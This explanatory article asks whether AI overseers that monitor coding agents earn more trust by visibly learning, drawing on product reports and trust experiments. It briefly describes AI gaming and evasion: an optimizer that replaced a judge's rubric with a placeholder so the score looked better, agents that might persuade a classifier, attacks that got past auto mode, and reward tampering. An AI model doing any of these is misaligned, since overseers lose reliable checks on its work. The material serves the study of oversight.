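# Does an AI overseer deserve more trust if it appears to learn from its mistakes?

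## What is an AI overseer, and how can one learn from its mistakes?

An AI overseer is an AI system that checks, scores, approves or blocks the work of another AI system. Companies use overseers because AI systems now produce more answers and take more actions than people can review, and because people who do review them soon stop doing it carefully. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people approve 97% of the permission prompts they see in Claude Code, a product in which Anthropic's AI model writes and runs code for a user. An overseer can take over that job, but it will also make mistakes. Many overseers now change in response to their mistakes.

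Common forms of AI overseer include judges, guards and reviewers. A judge scores or ranks answers, and developers use the results to compare models, select training data or reward a model during training. A guard screens requests before a model answers them and refuses those it classes as harmful. A reviewer examines the proposed actions or code of an AI agent (a system that acts on its own over many steps) and approves or objects.

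### Two reviewers in use

Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews an AI agent's actions, became the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans on August 14, 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the design. Routine actions such as reading files run without review. For riskier ones, a separate model called the classifier reads the user's messages and the command that the agent wants to run. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, and only the actions it flags get a slower check that reasons step by step.

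Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The gap is very large, though the human figure may be too low because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no codebase of their own to lose.

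OpenAI has a similar system for Codex, its coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a sealed-off area where the agent can do little damage. A second agent reviewed the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to carry on, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

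### Missed harms and false alarms

Suppose such a reviewer sees 10,000 actions by coding agents. Of these, 200 are harmful, such as deleting somebody's data or sending a password outside the company. The reviewer blocks 160 of the harmful ones and lets 40 through. Each of the 40 is a missed harm, or false negative, so the miss rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Blocking a harmless action is a false alarm, or false positive. Researchers use the term over-refusal for blocking harmless requests or actions.

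The share of harmful actions in this example is probably far higher than in ordinary use, but the miss rate is realistic. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on real dangerous actions by Claude Code and a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on ordinary traffic. At that false-alarm rate, the imaginary reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,800 harmless actions, about as many as the harmful actions it would miss. Its log would then contain about 200 blocks and 9,800 approvals, as would a perfect reviewer's.

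An overseer can miss fewer dangerous actions by blocking more harmless ones, and vice versa. Auto mode's fast filter, used alone, misses 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocks 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. A report that an overseer "now makes fewer mistakes" therefore means little unless it includes both rates.

False alarms are much easier to notice than missed harms, because a false alarm stops somebody's work and gives that person a reason to complain. The products also make false alarms easier to report. Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode describes a tab that lists recently denied actions, and a dialog that appears after several blocks and offers to "teach" the classifier about the user's environment. A harmful action that the classifier approves does not appear in the tab or trigger the dialog. For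 Copilot code review, an AI reviewer of proposed code changes, GitHub (2026) lets users mark any of its comments "Incorrect", but users have no comment to mark when it misses a bug.

Some problems that an overseer misses are discovered later. A deleted production database gets noticed within minutes, whereas a leaked password may go unnoticed for months. People can also catch what the overseer missed. *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* (Zhao) describes how Bugbot, Cursor's code reviewer, takes in human reviewers' comments about bugs it failed to flag. This works only while people still read the same code, and the main attraction of an overseer is that people can stop reading it.

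Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, model this mathematically for the automated moderation of social media posts. Their paper is theoretical and uses no data. Users who appeal or report are a skewed sample, so nobody can estimate the total number of errors from their appeals and reports, but these records do give a lower bound. If a platform reverses *R* of its own removals on appeal, and those reversals are sound, then it made at least *R* wrongful removals. Similarly, confirmed reports of harmful posts give a lower bound on the number of misses.

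The same reasoning applies to the reviewer of coding agents. Suppose users contest 25 blocks and a second look finds that 15 of them were wrong. The reviewer then raised at least 15 false alarms. Suppose also that the reviewer missed 40 harms but nobody reported any of them. The lower bound on missed harms is then zero, which is correct but uninformative.

Even the developer has trouble counting misses. Anthropic could measure false alarms on 10,000 real actions, but it had only 52 real dangerous ones, because an agent has to attempt something dangerous in a live session and someone has to capture and label it. The overseer missed 17% of them, or about nine, and with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on artificial cases instead, because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

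Commercial pressure adds to the imbalance. OpenAI says it accepted a somewhat lower catch rate for its code review agent in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a reviewer that raises too many of them. That is a sensible choice for a product, but it also means developers have the most reason to fix false alarms, since those are the errors users complain about.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

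Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person. Lee and See also note another widely used definition, closer to action, that describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's conduct. In this second sense, a person trusts an overseer if they are willing to depend on it when the outcome is uncertain.

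Reliance is trust shown in behaviour, such as adopting a system's advice or letting its approvals stand. Trust makes reliance more likely, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and people may rely on a system they do not much trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a study based on interviews and think-aloud sessions with students, found that they had low trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily, and that the reverse was true for human experts. The AI was easier to reach, and the students could ask it things anonymously. A default setting may well lead people to rely on an AI overseer in the same way, since many of those who now depend on auto mode presumably never formed a view of it.

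Trustworthiness is how much a system deserves to be relied on, regardless of what anyone believes about it. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) likewise distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the thing trusted. Both depend on the task. For example, a reviewer might be very good at spotting deleted files but poor at spotting leaked passwords.

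Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and a system's real capability. Overtrust is trust that exceeds capability. They cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned and drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of capability, as when paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Resolution is their term for how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is low, people's trust hardly changes even if a system gets much better or worse, which matters a great deal when the system's capability changes from week to week.

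Questionnaires about trust cannot show whether people rely on a system in the right cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice with this in mind. They adopt a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. That standard is reasonable for an adviser but close to impossible to meet with an overseer, because the person would have to find the 40 bad approvals among 9,800, which is the job they handed over. They mostly have to trust the overseer as a whole or not at all, so they look for general signs that it works well, and learning from mistakes seems to be one.

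Perceived learning is an observer's belief that a system improves after its errors, whether or not it does. Suppose the reviewer approves a command that wipes out a colleague's work. The user corrects it, and the next day it blocks the identical command. The reviewer appears to have learned, but the user can't tell from this one block what has changed. The reviewer may have picked up a general lesson that halves its misses, or it may have memorised one command and still miss the other 39 harmful actions. It may also have started to block every command that looks vaguely similar.

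To find out which of these happened, we need held-out cases, which are test cases kept from everyone and everything involved in updating the system. Anthropic reports one such test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks that got past auto mode and shared a set of them. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the code and data it was protecting. Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The updated auto mode caught about half of the attacks the old version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version would have caught. This is evidence of real improvement, at least against artificial attacks, but a user who looked only at the successes would not have noticed the small loss.

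### Four routes for a correction

A system's error signal is the information that shows it was wrong. This may be a human correction, a complaint or a test result. The signal's effect on an overseer, and how much control people keep, depend on where the correction enters the system.

| Route | Who approves the change? | How fast does it act? | Can people inspect it? | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
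| Memory update | Often only an automatic check | From the next case, or at the next refresh | Yes, as stored text | Yes, entry by entry |
| Rewritten instruction or rubric | A user, an administrator or an automatic process | Usually from the next review or session | Yes, as ordinary prose | Yes, rule by rule |
| Online fine-tuning | The developer, largely through automatic tests | Within hours | Only through its effects on behaviour | Only by restoring an earlier version |
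| Periodic retraining | The developer | At the next release | The training examples, yes; the changed weights, no | Only by restoring an earlier version |

A memory update changes the stored notes or cases that a model reads before it answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its behaviour. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that works this way. Each entry in its memory pairs the conditions for blocking a request with the conditions for allowing a harmless one that looks similar, because a memory that holds only attacks makes a guard more likely to refuse harmless requests. After each pair of test requests, one harmful and one benign, a language model decides whether to create, update or delete an entry, and another writes the text. An ordinary program then rejects entries that break the format, duplicate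 an existing one or exceed the memory's capacity, but it doesn't check whether the lesson is right. *LiSA* (2026) describes a slower variant that collects users' reports and updates the guard's memory periodically, which leaves time for someone to review the changes.

The most familiar way to correct an AI overseer is to rewrite its instructions. The rules for auto mode are written in plain English. Within some limits, a user who is tired of seeing a routine action blocked can approve the correction themselves by adding a rule that permits the action. Anthropic provides commands that print the current rules and restore the defaults. It also prevents the classifier from reading these rules from a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

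Bugbot automates more of this. It turns downvotes, replies and human comments into candidate rules, tests them against new code, activates some and later disables those that draw bad reactions. A team has to turn the feature on and can edit or delete any rule. Cursor's *Bugbot* documentation describes a command that lists every rule used in a review.

Readable changes protect people only if somebody reads them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prototype in which one model rewrote the instructions of a judge that scored code from 1 to 5. The model replaced the judge's whole rubric with a placeholder, and the judge stopped producing scores. The test software silently filled in a 3 for every missing score, and because 3 was near the human average, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The software then adopted the empty rubric as an improvement. A person would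 have spotted the problem at a glance. In Wahi's later design, no component can both propose and apply a change, and the system returns to the last good version when repeated attempts fail.

Online fine-tuning changes a model's weights while it is in use, based on feedback on its recent work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor does this for Composer, a model that writes code. The company turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs tests to catch serious regressions and releases the result, as often as every five hours. Composer is not an overseer, so the case shows how quickly a model can be updated this way but little about how good an overseer the method would produce. Nobody can tell from the new weights what the model learned from a particular piece of feedback, or remove that one lesson and keep the rest.

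In periodic retraining, the developer collects corrections and occasionally trains a new version on them. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) updates judges on batches of verified verdicts. It penalises needless departures from the previous version and mixes in old cases to preserve the judge's earlier training. If the developer also leaves the overseer's memory and instructions unchanged between releases, the overseer is frozen, meaning it uses the same weights, notes and rules until somebody approves the next version. Users who correct it may see no change for weeks, even if their corrections end up in the next release.

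Retraining can also make a model worse while appearing to fix its mistakes. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) describes a system that automatically retrains small language models, though the example here does not involve an overseer. On a benchmark for sorting user requests, the system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining failures, and accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5%. A test detected the drop, and the system went back to the earlier version. Without such a test, small losses like this could build up unnoticed over many updates, which is one form of drift.

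### Two questions about trust

Faster routes to learning tend to be more visible. An overseer that takes a correction into memory can show the user a changed answer the same afternoon, while a frozen one may look as if it never learns, though its developer may be testing each release more carefully. The title question therefore has two parts. The first is whether visible learning raises people's trust, which experiments can answer by letting people watch a system err and change. The second is whether it should, which depends on whether updated overseers miss less harm without blocking more harmless work, whether the gains last, and whether the error signal is sound. Users can make mistakes in the feedback they give, and a system might even influence the signal, which researchers call reward tampering. People could come to trust the imaginary reviewer a little more every week while it went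 on missing 40 harmful actions out of 200.

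## Do people trust an AI more when they see it learn?

Experiments on forecasting and advice tools suggest that people mostly do trust an AI more when they see it learn. People who watched a forecasting program improve followed its advice far more closely than people who watched one make errors of similar size without improving. Describing a program as one that learns also made people more willing to use it. None of these experiments involved an AI overseer. This matters because people may never discover the harms an overseer misses, whereas they can see a forecaster's errors as soon as the real figure arrives.

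### The belief that machines cannot learn

Psychologists studied people's resistance to formulas long before modern AI. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, discussed evidence that linear models predict numerical outcomes, such as a graduate student's grades, better than expert intuition does. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. People were still reluctant to use such models. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, list the explanations that scholars had offered for this reluctance, and they credit Dawes with the explanation that algorithms cannot learn. This is true of a formula with fixed weights, which makes the same mistake every time it is applied to the same case.

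Dietvorst and colleagues thought these explanations rested too much on anecdote, so they ran five studies with almost 2,400 participants in total. In the first, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Three groups first went through 15 practice cases. One group saw the model's results, another saw their own, and the third saw both. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, $1 for each of ten predictions that came close enough to the truth.

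The model was the better bet. It would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own predictions. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same thing when participants ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, a task in which people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. They found it again when the alternative to the model was a stranger's predictions. Of the participants who saw both forecasters practise, 83% saw the model win, and even these winners' witnesses were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform. (In one of the two airline studies, that last difference was small enough to be chance.)

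Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion. The term now usually means tending to prefer human judgement to an equally good or better algorithm, especially after seeing the algorithm err.

Some of the loss of confidence was justified, because people had expected too much of the model. In the larger airline study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to place about 30 of the 50 states in exactly the right position, but it got only about six right. However, people did not lose confidence in human forecasters as consistently. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in the model in all four studies that tested this, while seeing a human perform lowered confidence in the human in only one of them, even though the human made larger errors.

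Beliefs about learning may explain part of the difference. In four of the studies, Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). On average, participants rated the human better at learning from mistakes (3.67 to 3.91 across the studies) and at improving with practice (3.63 to 3.85). They rated the model better at other things, such as weighing information consistently.

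These ratings were exploratory, so they don't show that the belief about learning caused the aversion. Participants who had just bet against the model had a reason to think poorly of it. They were also right that this model didn't learn, since it stayed the same throughout the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that convincing people that models can learn might reduce algorithm aversion, but this would be misleading if the model can't learn.

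Algorithm aversion has other possible explanations. In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) examined the role of convention. People are used to humans doing most of these jobs and may judge a machine harshly partly because it is the unusual choice. Algorithm aversion also does not appear everywhere. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) found none when people evaluated answers to economic questions. To find out whether learning matters, researchers had to vary it.

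### Watching an adviser improve

Berger, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Watch Me Improve*, did this with 452 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Participants imagined managing a call centre with a new client and had to forecast how many calls would come in on a given day. They knew that an average day brought 5,000 calls, and they received six facts about the day they were forecasting, such as the day of the week, whether the client was running a promotion, and how much recent traffic the client's website had received.

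Each participant made eight training forecasts and then a ninth that affected their pay. In four of the six groups, participants trained with an adviser. In each training round, they made a forecast, saw the adviser's forecast and then saw the true number, so they could judge how far off both forecasts were. The adviser was an "Industry Expert" for two of these groups and "Prediction Software" for the other two. In each pair, only one group's adviser improved over the eight rounds. The remaining two groups trained alone and got an adviser, human or software, only in round nine.

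Berger and colleagues invented both the expert and the software. They wrote the forecasts in advance and gave the human and the algorithm identical ones. The improving adviser was off by 12.0% in the first round, then by 7.8%, 6.2%, 5.5%, 5.1%, 4.8%, 4.6% and finally 4.5%. The other adviser's errors went up and down between 4.5% and 6.3%, and also ended at 4.5%. Over all eight rounds, the improving adviser was less accurate, with an average error of 6.3% against 5.5%. A separate trial run with 267 people confirmed that participants perceived more learning in the improving advisers.

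In round nine, participants made a forecast, saw the advice and could then revise their forecast. Berger and colleagues measured reliance by how far they moved, using a standard measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (adviser's forecast − first forecast)

Suppose a participant first forecasts 5,000 calls, the adviser forecasts 5,400, and the participant settles on 5,300. The participant has moved 300 of the 400 calls towards the adviser's forecast, so the weight of advice is 75%. Ignoring the advice scores 0% and copying it scores 100%. Scores can also fall outside that range. A participant who settles on 5,500 scores 125%, and Berger and colleagues kept such answers as they were.

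The average weight of advice in each group was as follows.

| What participants had seen of the adviser | Human adviser | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| Eight rounds of errors, no improvement | 64.2% | 39.9% |
| Eight rounds of errors, steady improvement | 54.9% | 63.6% |

Participants who had not yet seen the algorithm perform gave it a lot of weight. Those who saw it err without improving gave it little more than half as much, a difference of 35 percentage points. Those who saw it err and improve gave it about 24 points more than the group that saw no improvement, which made up most of that difference.

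Chance would not easily produce a loss or a recovery this large, but the true size of both is very uncertain. Individual answers varied widely, and Berger and colleagues report standard errors of 11 to 13 percentage points for similar comparisons, so the benefit of improving could plausibly be anything from a few points to more than 40. The evidence that participants preferred the human to the algorithm when neither improved is even weaker, despite the wide gap in the table.

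People relied no more on a human expert who improved than on one who didn't, and if anything slightly less. Berger and colleagues had expected improvement to matter only for the algorithm, because people already assume that humans learn. The improving algorithm was more accurate in the later rounds, with an average error of 4.75% over the last four, so participants might have been responding to its recent accuracy rather than to its learning. But the improving expert had exactly the same record, and people didn't rely on that expert more. This makes it more likely that the display of learning changed people's minds about the software specifically, though with around 70 to 90 people in each group the comparison is far from decisive.

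### Was it reasonable to rely on the learner?

It was reasonable for people to give more weight to the learner, even though its average was worse. The bonus in round nine depended on the error in that round, and the learner's errors had fallen every time. A sensible participant would have expected an error of about 4.5% from the learner and about 5.5% from the other algorithm, whose record had no trend.

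We can also work out roughly how much weight each algorithm deserved. Let *h* be the typical size of the participant's own errors and *a* the typical size of the adviser's. Assume that the two err independently and that neither tends to aim too high or too low. If the final forecast gives the adviser a weight of *w*, its expected squared error is proportional to *w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*². This is smallest when

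*w* = *h*² ÷ (*h*² + *a*²).

When the participant and the adviser are equally good, the formula gives 50%, so the participant should move halfway towards the adviser's estimate. In an earlier trial, Berger and colleagues found that 248 participants working alone had an average error of 5.5%. Using that figure for *h* gives these results.

| Algorithm | Error to expect in round nine | Best weight | Actual weight |
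|---|---|---|---|
| Did not improve | 5.5% (its average) | 50% | 39.9% |
| Improved, judged by its average | 6.3% | 43% | 63.6% |
| Improved, judged by its latest round | 4.5% | 60% | 63.6% |

If the trend in the learner's errors is a good guide, participants gave the learner very nearly the right weight and undervalued the other algorithm. They relied on the learner far too much if we judge it by its whole record, but I would go with the trend here, because the errors fell smoothly over eight rounds of the same kind of task and the task didn't change before the ninth.

 

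People's 74.6% reliance on an algorithm whose errors they hadn't seen would have been right only for an adviser with an error of about 3.2%, much lower than either algorithm's. It was therefore reasonable for people to rely less on the algorithms after seeing their errors. But they cut their reliance on the non-improving algorithm too far, to a level that would suit an adviser with an error of about 6.8%.

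The calculation is rough. These participants may have become better forecasters than the people in the earlier trial because they had eight rounds of practice, and an average weight can combine people who copied the advice with people who ignored it. The learner's record was also unusually easy to read. Berger and colleagues point out that real machine learning can involve temporary setbacks, but their scripted adviser never had one.

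### Learning that people only read about

Most people know an AI system only by its name or a description, not from seeing repeated forecasts alongside the right answers. In *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) tested the effect of such information in seven preregistered studies. They concluded that people avoid algorithms partly because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, cannot learn from mistakes, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn makes people more willing to use it.

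People who only read that an algorithm learns have not seen it correct an error, and the description can mislead them even when it is accurate. Berger and colleagues distinguish systems that learn only before release from systems that keep learning in use, and "machine learning" covers both. A frozen overseer, which learns only before release, is normally a product of machine learning, but it will repeat a mistake until its developer releases a new version. Someone who relies on it more because of the phrase may expect it to keep learning in use, which it doesn't.

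*Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies of a more specific label, with 1,167 participants. The researchers labelled some algorithms "learning", meaning that their predictions became more precise over time. Participants did financial or healthcare tasks with money at stake, and either chose between forecasters or decided how far to follow an algorithm's advice. They used the labelled algorithms more than the others. Once the advice's accuracy had risen past a certain threshold, their use of the labelled algorithms also increased more.

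On a charitable reading of the second finding, the label may have led people to watch for improvement and respond when they found it, making their trust follow the system's capability more closely. Lee and See would call that better resolution. On a less charitable reading, the label made people give the algorithm extra credit for gains that an unlabelled algorithm had also made. Either way, the benefit depends on people being able to see how accurate the advice is.

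Even labels that have nothing to do with learning can affect people's choices. *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems* (Kausel, Chacón and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered studies in which participants consistently preferred the term "algorithm" to "chatbot". The choice of term also affected whether they followed the advice. A learning label doesn't always help, either. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) found that consumers were less forgiving of a brand's failure when the algorithm behind it used machine learning.

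Companies that sell AI overseers already describe them as learning. Cursor announced that Bugbot "now self-improves", and users of auto mode are invited to "teach" its classifier. If the results on labels carry over, such wording will make people rely on these products more, whether or not the changes reduce mistakes.

### From forecasters to overseers

The experiments have limits that would matter for any AI system. Many participants were online workers, and Berger and colleagues suspect that theirs were more comfortable with technology than most people. The stakes were also low. A bad choice in Dietvorst's studies cost at most $10, and a bad forecast in Berger's cost part of a small bonus. If an AI reviewer approved the deletion of a customer's database, an engineer might be much less impressed to see it block the same command the next day.

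Participants also had to stay for the whole demonstration. Berger's improving algorithm was at its worst in the first round, when it was off by 12%, and nobody could switch it off before it got better, as they might have outside an experiment. In *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022) had 401 participants make financial predictions for 18 days, and found that they penalised inaccurate algorithms more than equally inaccurate humans. The penalty was strong at first and then tended to fade. Because the study lasted 18 days, it is better evidence about lasting reliance than a single session. It suggests that people may rely much less on a system that makes its worst mistakes early, even if it improves quickly. A developer could avoid this by letting an overseer do its early learning in tests, but then users would not see it learn.

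An overseer is also harder to replace than the algorithm in the forecasting experiments, where people who lost faith in it could easily use their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues found that participants who were equally confident in the model and the human mostly bet on the human. Someone who loses faith in an overseer would have to review thousands of actions personally or stop the agents from working. They may well keep using an overseer they no longer trust, so a fall in trust might affect reliance less than it did in the experiments.

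Berger's experiment differs from AI oversight most in how often people see errors. Every forecast in the experiment was off by some amount, and participants learned the amount at once. An overseer makes yes-or-no decisions, and most of them are correct. The imaginary reviewer makes 40 wrong blocks and 40 wrong approvals in 10,000 decisions, so someone would have to check 125 decisions, on average, to find one error. A person who checked eight at random, the number of training rounds in Berger's experiment, would have about a 94% chance of finding no errors.

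Almost no one who checked so few decisions would notice if a reviewer halved its errors. Users would have to judge its learning from the occasional mistake they noticed and corrected, or from what the developer told them. They are therefore more like the participants who read a description or a label than those who watched an adviser improve.

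## When does visible learning fail to raise trust, or lower it?

Users of an AI overseer will often see it learn only after correcting it themselves. Participants in Berger's experiment watched an algorithm improve without having to correct its errors. People who have to fix a system's mistakes may react differently. In one experiment, they trusted the system less than people who made no corrections, whether or not it improved. Other experiments suggest that people sometimes prefer a steady record to an improving one, and that they put more of the blame on a learning algorithm when something goes wrong.

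### Correcting the system

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, showed 153 people photographs in which a computer system had supposedly drawn a box around every human face. The researchers had actually prepared the boxes by hand, and some faces had no box while some boxes surrounded things that were not faces. Each participant saw three rounds of 30 photographs, with 18 errors in total. The system's accuracy rose from 70% to 80% to 90% for some participants, stayed at 80% for others, and fell from 90% to 70% for the rest.

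About half of the participants had to fix each mistake by deleting wrong boxes and drawing missing ones. The researchers told them the system would use these corrections to update itself between rounds, and added a 45-second wait to make this believable. The other participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong, and had no reason to think the system would change.

At the end, everyone rated three statements about the system, such as "The system performs reliably", on a seven-point scale. People who had fixed the mistakes gave lower ratings, and they had also given lower estimates of the system's accuracy after each round. The loss of trust was much the same whether or not the system improved, although Honeycutt and colleagues had expected corrections to raise trust when it improved and lower it when it didn't.

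Participants who saw accuracy rise reported clear improvement. Among those who fixed mistakes, people who saw accuracy rise were also more convinced that the system was using their corrections properly than people who saw accuracy stay the same. Yet the improvement had no detectable effect on trust. Only about 50 people viewed each version of the system, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. The loss of trust from fixing mistakes was fairly small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

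The experiment could not show what caused that loss, because the people who fixed the boxes were also the only ones who thought the system was updating.

### Believing that a system is learning

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) separated the two possible causes in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They used the same task with 107 participants and kept the system's accuracy at 80% in every round. Some participants fixed the boxes, and others only marked the photographs as right or wrong. The researchers told about half of each group that the system was updating from their answers, although it never changed.

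Being in the group that expected updates had no significant effect on perceived accuracy (p = 0.676) or trust. Fixing the boxes also had no significant effect on trust, but it made people more likely to think that the system had changed for the worse. It also lowered their estimates of the system's accuracy, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all groups, estimates of accuracy fell between the first and third rounds, though the system's actual accuracy stayed the same.

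The abstract of the 2026 paper gives a stronger impression than the results section. In the abstract, Honeycutt and colleagues report that corrections on a task with objectively right answers lowered trust "regardless of whether the system accuracy improved". They found this in 2020, but their new experiment found no significant effect on the trust scale, and accuracy did not change in any of the paper's three experiments. The new experiment is also not a fully independent check on the old one, because two of its four groups consist of people who took part in 2020.

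People who expected updates were only mildly convinced that the system was using their feedback correctly (their average agreement was 4.7 out of 7). They had good reason for doubt, since the system kept making mistakes at the same rate. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about systems that really improve, but it suggests that announcing an update does little to raise trust among people who can check the system's work and see no benefit.

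In the other two experiments, Honeycutt and colleagues used text instead. A program sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and showed the five words that had counted most in its decision. It was right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. One group only reviewed the results. A second group corrected the program's choice of subject and rated its five words, and a third did the same and also picked better words. Only the groups that gave feedback expected the program to update.

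In the first text experiment, the 144 participants' estimates of the program's accuracy rose in every round, even in the group that had no reason to expect a change. Honeycutt and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 94 students and varied the order of the passages, in case the fixed order had created the impression of progress. The estimates rose again, but much less. The order of the passages, or the change of participants, probably explains part of the original result but not all. Trust did not differ significantly between the feedback groups in either experiment.

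People thus saw performance decline with the photographs and improve with the texts, even though accuracy was 80% throughout. Evidently, people can perceive learning when a system has learned nothing and nobody has claimed that it has.

Participants in these experiments judged every item, whereas users of an overseer mostly respond to its blocks. Users could still see a similar level of accuracy. The imaginary reviewer of coding agents is right in 99.2% of all its decisions, but 40 of its 200 blocks are wrong. Someone who looked only at the blocks would see a system that is right 80% of the time, like the one in the photograph experiments. If correcting mistakes does lower trust, it would do so among people who already underestimate the overseer's overall accuracy.

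### A steady record or an improving one

People may also count early mistakes against a system that has since overcome them. *No Algorithm Aversion in Improving AI* (Milczarski, Borkowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot and four experiments on this with 905 people in Britain. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a human or an AI for a job, which is related to trust but not the same thing. The steady performers were good from start to finish. The improving performers started lower and reached the steady performers' level by the end, so their overall record was worse.

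In the pilot, 59 people helped select pictures of good and poor tattoos. In Experiment 1, 208 people saw an early tattoo and a recent one by the same artist or AI machine. They rated steady performers about 1.1 points higher than improving ones and didn't significantly prefer humans to AI.

In Experiment 2, by contrast, 195 people saw graphs of performance in sales, logistics, law and tattoo design, and rated improving performers about half a point higher than steady ones. They preferred humans to AI when performance was steady, but not when it was improving.

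Experiment 4 used tattoo design again, with 391 people, half of whom saw graphs and half pictures. Participants preferred humans overall, but less strongly when performance improved. Milczarski and colleagues pooled the three experiments and found that improvement reduced the human advantage by about 0.8 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 1.3.

A smaller human advantage could mean that the AI's rating rose or that the humans' rating fell. Readers can use the published estimates to calculate roughly how much each rating changed when the performer improved instead of staying steady.

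| Experiment | Change in the AI's rating | Change in the human's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1: pictures of tattoos | −0.95 | −1.29 |
| 2: graphs for four kinds of job | +0.88 | +0.19 |
| 4: pictures and graphs, tattoos only | +0.43 | −0.75 |

The AI clearly benefited from improving only in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, its rating fell by almost a point. In Experiment 4, the gap between humans and AI narrowed mostly because people gave lower ratings to humans who improved, and the AI's small gain could easily be due to chance. People still rated improving humans about 0.6 points above improving AI, so the paper's title is too strong.

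Milczarski and colleagues looked for a reason in Experiment 3, which asked 52 people to rate whether a performance came from innate talent (1) or learned skill (10). Improving performances scored 7.7 on average and steady ones 5.5. But all the performers were human, so the experiment doesn't show that people see an improving AI as one that has learned.

Milczarski and colleagues suggest that people value consistency in tattoo design because tattoos are permanent. The worst mistakes an overseer can let through, such as the deletion of a database, are also hard to undo. If Milczarski and colleagues are right, people might also prefer an overseer that was reliable from the start to one that became reliable after some harmful mistakes.

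### Blame for a machine that learns

People can also judge a system more harshly after it fails if they know it can learn. Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi told 310 people that Twitter had shown some users offensive posts by mistake. One group read that employees had chosen the posts, another that an algorithm had, and a third that a machine learning algorithm had. The third group also read that such algorithms learn from past data. Everyone then rated Twitter on a seven-point scale.

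People were more lenient towards Twitter when an ordinary algorithm was at fault than when employees were, but not when the algorithm could learn. The company's average rating was 4.76 with the ordinary algorithm, 4.21 with the machine-learning algorithm and 4.20 with employees.

Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi argue that people blame a thing more if it seems able to think and act for itself, and that learning makes an algorithm seem more able to do so. They found some support in a separate study about a fault in Fiat Chrysler cars. People saw an algorithm as less capable of thought and intention than employees, and therefore as less responsible, which partly explained why they judged the company less harshly when the algorithm was at fault. But that study did not compare learning algorithms with ordinary ones. In the Twitter study, people did not see the learning algorithm as significantly more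 human than the ordinary one, so the explanation remains uncertain.

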